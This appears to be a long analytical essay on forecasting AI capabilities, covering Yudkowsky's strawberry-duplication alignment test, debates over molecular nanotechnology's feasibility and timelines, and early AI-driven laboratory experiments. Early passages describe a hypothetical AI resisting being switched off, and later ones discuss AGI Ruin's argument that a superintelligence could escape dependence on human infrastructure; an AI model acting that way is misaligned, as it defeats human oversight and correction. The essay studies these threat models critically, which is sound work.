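Yudkowsky meant the task as a test of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Putting two strawberries on a plate raises no deep moral question, yet he thought that getting a very capable AI to do it "without destroying the universe" was already 90% of the work, if not 99%. He thought people were wrong to look for the difficulty in moral dilemmas or in finding a clever English sentence that would make a machine behave well. An AI trying to make as sure as possible that the strawberries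 reached the plate might stop people from switching it off, or build fortresses around the fruit. He also thought that nobody knew how to give a general intelligence any chosen goal. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) specifies that the AI must do nothing else after making the strawberries, and explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires a capable AI, and is the only part that measures ability. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it accepts limits, correction and being shut down. Soares expected an AI's abilities to extend to new fields much further than its good behaviour would, so an AI could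 pass the first part and fail the other two.

People have confused the difficulty of directing an AI at a task with the difficulty of the task itself. Soares considered it easier to get an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond than to get it to make the strawberries, because the diamond-making AI never has to stop and "diamond" is a simpler concept than "strawberry". He was ranking the tasks by how hard it is to direct the AI. One reader, who was mostly ranking them by how hard the work is, replied that the strawberries were probably easier, since the job is small and finite and someone can put the materials next to the machine.

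*identify goal concept*, an undated page from Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on alignment, describes a much simpler strawberry task. The AI only has to give someone a real strawberry rather than a plastic one. The page sets aside side effects and discusses only how to communicate the goal. In the comments, Christiano doubted that anyone could discuss this clearly without at least a rough model of the AI system. Yudkowsky replied that a goal concept describes the set of possible worlds the AI is trying to steer into.

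By 2023 the task had changed slightly. In *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, Yudkowsky asks for a copy of one particular strawberry. The copy should look the same under a standard optical microscope, but perhaps not under a scanning electron microscope, which shows finer detail. He was still talking about alignment, and added that nobody could make the problem easier by using a stupid AI, because the task needs technology that doesn't exist. He expected the solution to be "very primitive nanotechnology", though he thought very advanced biotechnology would also work.

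Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that the task sets the wrong standard for alignment. He says nobody could raise a human being whose values revolved around duplicating one strawberry, so Yudkowsky is demanding a way of forming values that may not exist. Pope also points out that developers can most easily instil behaviour for which they have many examples, and they have plenty of people following instructions but roughly none of people duplicating strawberries. Another critic argued that even a well-aligned AI would fail the task, because it would care about human life and so would not stand by, doing nothing else, while about 1.8 people die every second.

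These are good reasons not to treat the strawberries as a test that any safe AI must pass, but they don't affect how hard the strawberries would be to make. Pope treats making them as a research project. He would train an AI on broader aims, such as following instructions and doing research, and then work towards the strawberries through many steps of largely automated science under human supervision.

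### Insight or iteration

Later writers have used the strawberries to measure ability alone. A discussion on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI and rationality, began with the more general question of whether people could solve hard scientific problems by splitting them into pieces that an AI can finish in about a week. One commenter doubted it, because research depends on many high-level decisions that require a deep understanding of the subject. For example, a person with no university mathematics couldn't usefully advise the mathematician Terence Tao on how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. When the pieces are only a week long, the plan for fitting them together becomes very large and complicated. Either that planning is easy enough for an AI to do without the person, or it is hard and the whole project will be slow.

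Another commenter replied that the Riemann hypothesis mainly needed an insight nobody had yet had, while the strawberries mainly needed iteration. In this commenter's view, people knew roughly what they would have to achieve to make the strawberries, but would have to try a huge number of small, finicky things. The commenter also expected AI systems to fail in different ways from people, for example by getting stuck without noticing, so human supervisors would remain useful.

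The doubter thought it wild to call making the strawberries routine laboratory work, since people seemed extremely confused about how to do it and the simplest route might go through nanotechnology. The advocate of iteration replied that nobody was confused about what the job involved. It meant solving a very large number of moderately hard problems, and many of the solutions would apply only to one species or even one genome. The advocate guessed that it would take a thousand people a hundred years, using mostly human labour, with computers and an industrial civilisation to support the work.

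The proposal was to breed a simplified strawberry that develops as predictably as possible, grow two of them away from the parent plant in tightly controlled conditions, and correct their growth until they matched.

The doubter's main objection was that growth is chaotic. Small differences between two growing fruits become large after a few rounds of cell division, so no one could set the right conditions in advance. Something would have to observe and control the cells as they grew, and probably control which ones died. The advocate of iteration agreed and said the corrections might have to be finer than a single cell. The doubter also saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since a fruit normally develops inside structures the parent plant has already made. The reply was that researchers had started tomato fruits from flowers in culture decades ago, and that this step looked easy compared with the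 others, though only trying it would tell. The advocate of iteration fully expected researchers to find that the plan as sketched wouldn't work, and to find better approaches along the way.

These replies concede a good deal, because correcting growth inside a living fruit, more finely than cell by cell, depends on tools that nobody has. Inventing them would come close to what Yudkowsky called very advanced biotechnology, and the advocate of iteration thought Yudkowsky had probably expected something of that kind, such as printing living tissue. But the doubter didn't show that the tools need a breakthrough, and a century of ordinary research might produce them. The estimate of a thousand people for a hundred years has no calculation behind it, so it supports little more than the claim that the job would be enormous.

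The difference between Yudkowsky's two wordings also matters more here than it did in his argument about alignment. The iterative plan begins by redesigning the strawberry, so it suits the wording that asks for a matched pair. It would be little use for the task he described on Bankless, where the AI has to copy an existing strawberry, including its irregularities. Someone would first have to map that strawberry and then build or grow another to match, which would be much harder without a new technology for placing cells.

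### What a judge would need

A judge would first have to decide what "identical" means. One reader doubted that "identical at the cellular level" was a scientific concept. It could mean that the two fruits have the same number of cells of each type, that the same types of cell are in the same places, or that corresponding cells also have the same size and shape. The optical microscope standard is stricter than any of these, because a microscope also shows nuclei and some other structures inside the cells. The judge would also need to set a tolerance, because cells swell and die, and two fruits that matched in the morning might not match by evening.

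Once the judge had settled this, checking would be easier than it sounds, though it would destroy the strawberries. The judge could preserve both fruits at the same moment, cut them up, and compare cells at random places chosen after the developer had handed the fruits over. If the judge made 3,000 comparisons and found no mismatch, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one cell in a thousand differed.

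Developers might also exploit the vagueness of the word "strawberry". The page *identify goal concept* assumes that people know what a strawberry is if nobody is deliberately trying to fool them, but a developer with money at stake might try to. The iterative plan involves reducing the plant's genome as far as possible while people would still call the result a strawberry, and the judge would have to decide where that limit lies.

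The condition that the AI do nothing else is even harder to judge, because any machine that makes a strawberry has to get the atoms and energy from somewhere. A defender of the task explained that the AI mustn't steer the world at large or have a big direct effect on it, and suggested putting everything it needed into a room, or a football stadium if necessary. Another critic thought the task was less simple than it looked, because the phrase "undesirable side effects" hid a great deal of complexity. A forecaster who only wants to measure ability can drop the condition, but the task would then no longer test control, which was Yudkowsky's subject.

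One reader suggested Wozniak's coffee test instead, in which a robot makes coffee in a home it has never entered, because people could easily check whether the robot had affected anything outside the home. The defender replied that such a robot could be far less intelligent, and that a person could steer it by remote control. People already know how to make coffee, which is largely why the test is easier to check and also why it reveals much less about a superintelligence.

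### What success or failure would show

Two matching strawberries would not prove that a superintelligence had made them. A large human institute might have made them through patient work, as might Pope's supervised AI researchers or human engineers using a set of specialised AI systems. One LessWrong reader thought the specialised systems could do it even through nanotechnology, with no AI planning more than a month ahead. To distinguish these cases from superintelligence, a forecaster would have to limit the time and human labour allowed. Success within a year by an AI working alone would be strong evidence of something far beyond present science, while success after a century of work by a thousand people would mainly show that the project was well funded.

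Funding the project would be hard because nobody wants the strawberries. The advocate of iteration ended the plan by joking that the project would go bankrupt because its product had no value. A thousand people working for a hundred years would cost $20 billion, assuming $200,000 per person-year, and much of what they learned would apply only to that strawberry. A developer who found a shortcut through nanotechnology would have far more profitable uses for it. So if no one has made the strawberries by 2035, forecasters will have learned almost nothing about AI, because nearly everyone expects that result.

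A $1 billion prize could give developers a reason to try. It would also help to distinguish insight from patience, since it would attract only those who expected to do the job for less than a twentieth of the $20 billion. Forecasters could then ask whether an AI would win the prize within two years of the arrival of TED-AI. People who expect new physical technology to follow almost at once should give this a much higher probability than people who accept the intelligence explosion but expect the technology to be delayed by experiments that faster thinking can't speed up, such as growing fruit. The question wouldn't separate gradualists from those who regard AI as a normal technology, because both would expect the answer to be no. The question would also need a second judge to decide when TED-AI had arrived.

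Nobody seems to have proposed such terms, and the task has been useful in debate without them. Yudkowsky's listeners only had to accept that the strawberries were possible and very hard to make, and then ask how they would get an AI to make them and stop. The LessWrong commenters argued over how anyone would do the work, and discovered that they disagreed about how new technology comes about. Comparing their probabilities for identical strawberries by 2030 would not have revealed this, since both would presumably have been close to zero.

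## Molecular manufacturing

Yudkowsky expected an AI to make the strawberries with a primitive form of nanotechnology, and nanotechnology is also his usual example of what a superintelligence could build. He means molecular manufacturing, in which nanoscale machines build objects by guiding molecules into place. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and atoms are typically 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres wide. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992). Writers now often call molecular manufacturing atomically precise manufacturing, or APM.

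### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until enough of them react. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together so that each reaction happened only where the designer wanted it. He designed the machines from very stiff, diamond-like materials and assumed they would work in a vacuum. The smallest machines would pass their products to slightly larger ones, which would join them into bigger parts, and so on up to objects a person could hold.

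Drexler expected these machines to be fast, because a stiff part that moves only a few nanometres can repeat the motion very often. They would also weigh little more than the molecules they handle, so they could process their own weight in a short time. By contrast, an atomic force microscope, which researchers can use to push single atoms, weighs at least a tenth of a gram, or about 10²² times as much as an atom. Drexler calculated that a full system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. It could also make more machines like itself, which would keep the machinery cheap.

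Nobody could build such a system in 1992, and this is still true. Drexler was doing exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show that a technology is possible, and roughly how well it would perform, before anyone can build it. He therefore preferred designs he could analyse to designs that might work best. For example, his computers use sliding rods, though he allowed that electronics might be better. He offered his performance figures as a minimum that later engineers should be able to beat if the design works at all.

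### Three versions of the technology

The word "nanotechnology" covers much more than Drexler's proposal. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, an online commentary on Drexler's book, many materials scientists take the word to mean carbon nanotubes and computer chips, while some science fiction fans think of swarms of self-replicating robots. Molecular manufacturing also has several versions, and notes of a conversation with Drexler published by Open Philanthropy (2015) warn readers to distinguish the capabilities in *Engines of Creation* from those in *Nanosystems* and from those in other people's versions.

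In 2022, Ben Snodin, who has a PhD in a relevant field and studied nanotechnology strategy at the research group Rethink Priorities, distinguished three versions of atomically precise manufacturing (APM). He gave rough probabilities that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build each one.

| Version | What it requires | Snodin's probability that it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Nanoscale machines with an exact atomic structure, which mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products that also have an exact atomic structure | Certain, because living cells do it |
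| Complex | An intricate system of very stiff machines that works in a vacuum, performs many operations a second, and feeds larger and larger assembly machines | About 50% |
| Consequential | Complex APM that makes a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery making a kilogram of product in three days or less | 5–25% |

Until a forecaster chooses one of these, "AI builds nanotechnology" could describe something that already happens or something that may be impossible. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that join amino acids into proteins, are core APM, so an AI that designed a protein and had a laboratory grow it in bacteria would arguably qualify. Complex APM would be extraordinary engineering, but it might be too unreliable or expensive to matter outside the laboratory. The consequential version would change the economy, although it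 would take days to make a kilogram, while the system in *Nanosystems* would take hours.

Yudkowsky's own wording has caused this kind of trouble. He used to talk about "diamondoid bacteria", meaning microscopic self-replicating machines made of diamond-like material. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal found that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase, and that chemists already use "diamondoid" for a particular family of hydrocarbons. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria. Titotal answered that this was worse, because covalent bonds hold together the molecules of every existing bacterium. Kokotajlo then suggested "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", which titotal said would be vastly preferable because it accurately described what Yudkowsky believed. That phrase is obviously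 too vague to serve as a resolution criterion.

Choosing a version also lets forecasters break a forecast into parts. In 2022, Snodin estimated the chance that transformative AI would arrive and develop nanotechnology at least roughly as powerful as consequential APM by 2040. He multiplied 16% for the AI arriving, 50% for the technology being possible, and 40% for the AI developing it in time, which gives about 3%. His 50% is higher than the table's figures for consequential APM because he also counted designs quite unlike Drexler's. He called the result very made up. If a forecaster now put the chance of the AI arriving at 90% and kept Snodin's other two numbers, the answer would be 18%, and most of the remaining doubt would be about whether the technology is possible and how quickly the AI could develop it.

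### The Feynman Grand Prize

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation founded by Drexler, wrote a far more precise nanotechnology task in the mid-1990s. Its Feynman Grand Prize offers $250,000 to the first team to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the main rules:

- The arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side. It must move to a series of positions anywhere within a 50-nanometre cube, with an accuracy of 0.1 nanometres, and make at least 1,000 accurate motions a second for a full minute.
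- The computing device must fit inside a cube 50 nanometres on a side and correctly add any two 8-bit binary numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. It must show its answer as a pattern of raised bumps on an atomically precise surface.
- The team must hand over at least 32 copies of each device for the judges to analyse and test to destruction.

A judge could apply these rules without deciding what nanotechnology is. But they lack a deadline and a rule about whether people or an AI must do the work, both of which a forecaster would need. They are also easy to misstate. Semiconductor Digest's *Diamandis to chair Feynman Grand Prize committee* (2004) described the computing device as fitting within "50-cubic nanometers". Taken literally, that is 1/2,500 the volume of a cube 50 nanometres on a side.

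The precise rules also contain a hidden assumption, as Finney (1996) pointed out in *Feynman Grand Prize comments* soon after the prize appeared. The rule about raised bumps would disqualify an all-electronic adder of the right size, although Drexler had never said that mechanical computers would turn out best. Another participant in the discussion defended the rule because a mechanical output can control other machines, and the prize was meant to encourage machines that build things. Finney answered that a computer needs to convert its signals into movement only once, at the end, so there was no reason to put a converter in every adder.

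Finney also noticed that the prize might either encourage people to build parts useful in a molecular factory or test whether anyone could build complicated objects at that scale. He thought a scale model of the Eiffel Tower would work just as well for the test. He suspected that the rules were based on the assumption that nanotechnology researchers would first gain very fine control over a few objects and later learn to make large quantities. If the field developed out of biotechnology instead, researchers would make large quantities from the beginning and gain precision later, and the prize would be almost irrelevant until the technology was complete.

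Thirty years later, nobody has claimed the money, according to Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes*. The institute also gives smaller annual prizes for research, and two of the winners later received Nobel Prizes, David Baker for designing proteins and Fraser Stoddart for molecular machines. Some of the field's most celebrated work has come from chemistry and biology, much as Finney thought it might. The unclaimed prize is therefore a weaker measure of the state of nanotechnology than it seems.

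Winning the prize would not establish consequential APM either. The arm has to move accurately but does not have to assemble anything. Even if all 32 arms were solid cubes of diamond, their total mass would be about a tenth of a trillionth of a gram. A kilogram is roughly ten million billion times as much. The prize also has no rule about cost.

### Yudkowsky's lower bound

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure, and gives nanotechnology as his concrete example. He says he uses it because people have analysed in some detail what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds". The essay sets no timetable, as *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to it, observes, but it implies that events would move quickly. One commenter on LessWrong reconstructed the reasoning behind that speed, which can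 be laid out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The laws of physics allow molecular manufacturing.
2. Human scientists could develop it in a few decades, say thirty years, if they made a great effort.
3. A superintelligence would do research several orders of magnitude faster than human scientists. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)
4. So a superintelligence could develop it in days or weeks.

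Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he thinks a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. He could therefore keep his conclusion even if nanotechnology proved impossible. People who discussed titotal's review disagreed about how much the failure of his example should matter. One argued that if the ten clearest examples of a general claim all failed, everyone would become less confident in the claim, so a single failure ought to count a little. Another replied that the change would be too small to measure. The first commenter was right in principle, but the second was describing a practical problem for forecasters, who need some other way to test a claim that survives the failure of its best-known example.

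### Whether physics allows it

In a review of the risks of atomically precise manufacturing (APM), Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether APM is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who debated Drexler in print in 2003. Smalley argued that no machine could have fingers small enough to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that atoms would stick to the fingers. He thought such control required something like an enzyme, and enzymes work in water, which would rule out much of what Drexler wanted to make. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would only position reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry. Drexler's defenders still accuse Smalley of refuting an unworkable scheme of his own invention. Smalley was right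 that all the working examples are soft and wet, but this doesn't show that a stiff, dry machine is impossible.

The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the molecular scale, heat keeps everything in violent motion and surfaces stick to one another. Cells use both effects, since random motion brings their parts together and the parts stick in the right arrangement. A miniature factory would have to counteract the same effects at every step, and Jones thinks it is probably a dead end. But his argument is mostly about which design works better. A worse design might still be possible, and even useful for jobs that cells can't do.

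The blogger bhauth goes further and argues that self-replicating machines can't be both fundamentally different from living cells and superior to them. In bhauth's view, controlled chemistry requires molecules that bend as they grip and release their targets, but such flexible molecules shake too much at ordinary temperatures for a rigid arm to place anything reliably with them. The machine's parts would also clump together without liquid inside, and a machine the size of a cell couldn't maintain a vacuum anyway. A machine that solved all these problems would need ribosomes, enzymes and amino acids, which would make it an ordinary cell with redundant rigid arms.

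Critics of the post objected that bhauth takes the problems one at a time and assumes a single solution to each, whereas a designer could change several things at once. One critic also thought bhauth used the wrong standard, because a dry machine might copy itself more slowly than a bacterium and still be worth having, just as newer chip factories use more energy per transistor but make better transistors. Much of bhauth's argument is about machines that operate in the open, like bacteria, and have to find their own materials. Drexler's factory could sit inside a sealed box with someone supplying purified ingredients, so the objection about vacuum is weaker against consequential APM than against what Yudkowsky described.

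Writers also disagree about how much biology could be improved. A LessWrong commenter argued that cells are already close to the physical limit, because the main constraint on a tiny robot is the energy it needs to copy and arrange information. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintains that organisms are nowhere near the limits of energy efficiency or material strength. Both could be partly right, because a cell might use about as little energy to copy its genes as physics permits and still be far weaker than diamond.

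People sometimes defend *Nanosystems* by saying that no one has refuted it, and Snodin counts this as some evidence in its favour. One scientist who commented on his post disagreed, arguing that researchers who decide Drexler's design won't work have little reason to say so in a journal, because it wouldn't help their research or careers. The commenter put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI below one in ten thousand, compared with Snodin's 1–2%. Snodin accepted the point about incentives but still gave some weight to the lack of a refutation.

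Much of the dispute about feasibility disappears if the factory can be made of any material, not just diamond-like ones. In the comments on titotal's review, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that some arrangement of atoms would form a general-purpose, self-copying factory made of diamond-like material, while titotal put it between 0 and 10%. When they allowed any material, Kokotajlo gave 95% to a factory much more impressive and programmable than ordinary life, and titotal gave more than 95% to something self-replicating that was "more impressive than bacteria and viruses". These aren't quite the same machine, and titotal had no idea how impressive it could be, but they were no longer arguing mainly about whether physics allows it.

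### What happened when people tried

Predictions that humans could develop molecular manufacturing within a few decades have a poor record. According to titotal, Drexler roughly estimated in 1995 that the technology would arrive in 2015, and Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to demonstrate the basic chemistry, assemble complex structures, learn to assemble them in parallel, and then build a factory. The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

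As far as titotal could tell, the collaboration's listed publications were all theory or simulation. Even the simulations showed problems. In one, a tool meant to deposit a pair of atoms on a surface failed to leave them behind four times out of five, and tools that touched each other could fuse. A later paper reported that the same tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had initially criticized it. The team spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of its surface. Diamond was so hard that it kept ruining the microscope tip, which the team then had to repair elsewhere. They moved to silicon and had more success, including making a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have faded in the early 2010s without placing any atoms on diamond.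 Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that, 33 years after researchers first moved single atoms with a microscope, nobody had used one to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

Titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, Drexler's kind of factory was at least 60 years away, if it ever came. Snodin thought the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years. At that rate, the rest would take another 315 years.

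These projections are weaker evidence of what a great effort could achieve. Snodin guessed that the world was spending $10–100 million a year on work reasonably well aimed at advanced nanotechnology, most of it on an approach he considered unpromising. A LessWrong commenter who was sceptical of fast timelines thought that human researchers would need about $1 billion, spent thoughtfully. At Snodin's rates, spending that much would take 10 to 100 years. Another commenter pointed out that Drexler had deliberately chosen diamond as a hard test case and expected several generations of machines in weaker materials to come first. The failure with diamond is therefore better evidence that enthusiasts underestimated the work than that it can't be done. Thirty years is optimistic for a well-funded programme, but the history doesn't rule it out.

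### How much faster a superintelligence would be

The LessWrong commenter who set out the steps of Yudkowsky's argument also concluded that Drexler and Yudkowsky agreed about nanotechnology if Drexler thought humans could build it in his lifetime. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had only added a belief about how fast a superintelligence does research. Anyone who accepted that humans could build the technology in thirty years, but rejected that a superintelligence could do it in a few days, was therefore disagreeing with Yudkowsky about the speed of research.

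The reply was that Drexler is much more cautious than Yudkowsky about how quickly engineering projects go, partly because of the properties of nanotechnology. The person replying doubted that AI would speed up the work more than tenfold. Many experiments need a product made in an earlier one, noise makes the results hard to predict, and microscopes that can image atoms are so sensitive to vibration that even checking a result is slow. So the two questions aren't entirely separate, because a superintelligence might speed up mathematics a thousandfold and nanotechnology by far less.

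In 2023, titotal expected AI to help with calculations, image analysis and microscope positioning over the following decade, but not to remove the need for slow physical work. That assessment assumed no intelligence explosion during the decade, which is much harder to assume given the forecasts of November 2026. For far more capable AI, titotal predicted that experiments would be the bottleneck. If the AI relied on people to order parts and prepare samples, the work would go at a human pace. To work without them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences helped by human workers could build one in under a year, or a couple of years at most.

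Kokotajlo suggested asking how many more orders of magnitude of each input (insight, experiments and computing power) the problem might need. Since nobody knows, a forecaster should spread the probability widely. As an illustration, he gave a 5% chance that the first extra order of magnitude would be enough, then assigned 5% of the remaining probability to the next, and so on. He guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50% chance of developing a very powerful kind of nanotechnology within a few years, but admitted that he had made the number up. The guess is hard to reconcile with the illustration. At 5% for each order of magnitude, a thousandfold increase in research gives only a 14% chance, and reaching 50% takes an increase of 13 or 14 orders of magnitude. To defend 50%, Kokotajlo would have to think that the problem is closer to being solved than his illustration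 implies, or that superintelligences would increase the relevant research enormously.

Another commenter tried to remove experiments from the question by imagining 10,000 of the smartest human scientists with perfect memories, a billion years to think, limited computing and effectively no new experiments. The commenter guessed a 40% chance that they could design the technology from what people already know. Anyone who would say 1% presumably believes that the missing knowledge has to come from the laboratory, so no increase in the speed of thought would change their mind.

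Kokotajlo's last argument was that someone reasoning like titotal in 1600 would have called cars, flying machines, moving pictures and thinking machines impossible, because natural philosophers then had no idea how to build them. titotal answered that a person who said in 1600 that these inventions were at least a century away would have been right, and that for every idea that transformed the world, a hundred others proved too expensive or didn't work. Kokotajlo replied that such a person would have said 5,000 years, by projecting the slow progress of the time forward. The world economy took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now, so on his reckoning "at least a hundred years" in 1600 corresponds to "at least three years" today. titotal's view was that nobody should confidently make a 5,000-year forecast.

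The comparison with 1600 is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 60 years, which assumes that research continues at its present rate, but it gives little support for any particular faster rate. Economic growth is only a loose guide to the speed of research, and it doesn't shorten a chemical test that takes a week.

### Thirty years, shortened

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the experiments. Suppose that human scientists would need thirty years, that a superintelligence does most of the work *s* times as fast, and that a fraction *f* of the thirty years consists of experiments that it can't hurry. The project then takes

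30 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) years.

| Share that AI can't hurry | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3.6 months | 11 days |
| 1% | 3.3 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 11.1 years | 9.2 years | 9 years |

Only one of these twelve answers is in days. If even 1% of the original thirty-year programme consists of experiments that can't be sped up, a thousandfold increase in speed still leaves four months of work. If the share is 10%, a thousandfold increase saves little more time than a hundredfold increase. Even at the highest speed, the superintelligence could finish within 30 days only if these experiments took no more than 19 days, which is less than 0.2% of the original thirty years.

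Yudkowsky's conclusion does not depend heavily on the thirty-year figure. If humans would really need 300 years, a superintelligence that sped everything up 1,000 times would still finish in under four months. A tenfold error in the human timescale therefore weakens the conclusion about as much as if 1% of the work consisted of experiments that cannot be sped up. The commenter who doubted that AI could speed up the work more than tenfold was in effect assuming that such experiments make up at least 10% of it.

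Nobody has measured the share for nanotechnology, and it is easy to overestimate. Independent experiments can run at the same time in different laboratories, so the share depends only on the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before. A superintelligence might also shorten this chain by simulating some experiments and avoiding others that humans would have tried and found useless. If the chain would have taken human researchers three years and the AI could skip nine-tenths of it, the 10% would become 1%. However, the AI might have to build the laboratory first. A year of construction would make little difference to the 30% row but would take up most of the time in all four cases that otherwise finish within a year.

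These calculations support a weaker version of Yudkowsky's conclusion better than they support the original. If the technology is possible and humans could develop it in thirty years, it is quite plausible that a superintelligence would develop it within a few years. To do so in days, it would need another way to get almost all the information that human researchers would get from slow experiments.

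### What the task could test

A forecaster could ask whether anyone will demonstrate consequential APM within two years of the arrival of superintelligence. Like the strawberry prize, this question would separate people who expect new physical technology almost at once from those who expect long delays, but it wouldn't distinguish between reasons for expecting a delay. It could also miss some people who expect rapid physical change but place nanotechnology in the last stage of an industrial explosion, after robots and factories have multiplied. Snodin, commenting on titotal's review, likewise expected nanotechnology to come relatively late among the technologies that advanced AI would develop, though perhaps still quite soon in absolute terms.

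The greater weakness is that consequential APM may be impossible, so failure would be little evidence against the fast view. Suppose that, if the technology is possible, superintelligence has a 90% chance of succeeding within two years on the fast view and a 5% chance on the slow view. If both sides put the chance that it is possible at 25%, the top of Snodin's range, their forecasts become 22.5% and about 1%. Success would multiply the odds on the fast view by 18, but failure would reduce them by only about a fifth, because the most likely explanation would be that the technology is impossible. If both sides were 95% sure that it was possible, failure would cut the odds by 85%.

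People could learn more from the question by asking for three numbers instead of one: the chance that a specified version of the technology is possible, the time a well-funded human programme would need, and the share of that time that a superintelligence couldn't shorten. Epoch AI has called for separate estimates of this kind for individual technologies. Kokotajlo and titotal would probably disagree most about the third number, but they could learn something about it before nanotechnology exists. Any laboratory that handed its research to an AI could measure how much of the work still took as long as before.

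## Laboratory experiments carried out by AI

Several laboratories have already given part of their research to AI, so forecasters can start measuring how much AI speeds up physical work. Many chemical reactions finish overnight, and an instrument can then measure the result, whereas nobody expects AI to produce identical strawberries or a nanofactory this year. Researchers can also repeat an experiment hundreds of times to get a success rate instead of a single yes or no. They need equipment and supplies, but usually don't have to build a factory or find customers first.

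The results are mainly relevant to how long experiments would delay new physical technology after an intelligence explosion. They matter less to gradualists and those who see AI as a normal technology, because both groups are mainly concerned with deployment.

### Five levels of autonomy

A headline about an AI that "runs a laboratory" can describe very different divisions of work. Suppose a paint company wants a red pigment that fades more slowly in sunlight. From least to most independent, an AI could:

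1. **Propose a hypothesis.** It suggests that a certain coating would protect the pigment.
2. **Design an experiment.** It specifies the samples, the comparisons and the measurements.
3. **Direct human hands.** It tells a technician what to do, looks at the results and gives the next instructions.
4. **Run automated equipment.** It sends instructions to robots, while people set the limits, fix faults and step in between rounds.
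5. **Close the loop unaided.** It interprets the measurements, chooses each new experiment, deals with faults and decides when it has an answer.

These levels measure how independently an AI works and are a poor guide to its intelligence. Even a thermostat closes a loop when it adjusts the heating in response to the temperature. An AI that directs a skilled technician can use any method the technician knows, while an AI that closes the loop may only be able to vary the ingredients of one recipe.

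### Proteins designed by GPT-6

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. For the main laboratory test, the models designed small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs must.

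GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional protein shapes for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%.

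This comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes for the five targets. More than half came from one target, so choosing five different targets could have changed the overall rate considerably.

The models did much better when they redesigned proteins that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of small antibodies, 70% bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as drugs, 66% still bound their targets. Starting from a working protein makes the job easier, so these rates show little about how well the models can design one from scratch.

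OpenAI also ran many tests entirely on computers. In one, which involved building a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The models may have memorised some of the benchmark material. OpenAI's earlier *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warned that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, because improvements may not carry over to the real world. The 35 proteins that bound in a laboratory are better evidence than these scores.

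On the scale above, GPT-6.2 reached the second level at most. It designed molecules, other models filtered them, and people ran the laboratory. Binding is also only an early step towards a useful drug. Researchers must still find out whether the protein is stable and safe, binds only to its target, and has the right biological effect.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

GPT-5, an older model, had already worked more independently. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected it to an automated laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science.

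Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. The possible mixtures are extremely numerous, and changing one ingredient can alter the best amount of another. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper mixture. It designed a batch of mixtures, and software checked that the lab's robots could make them. The robots made the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next batch.

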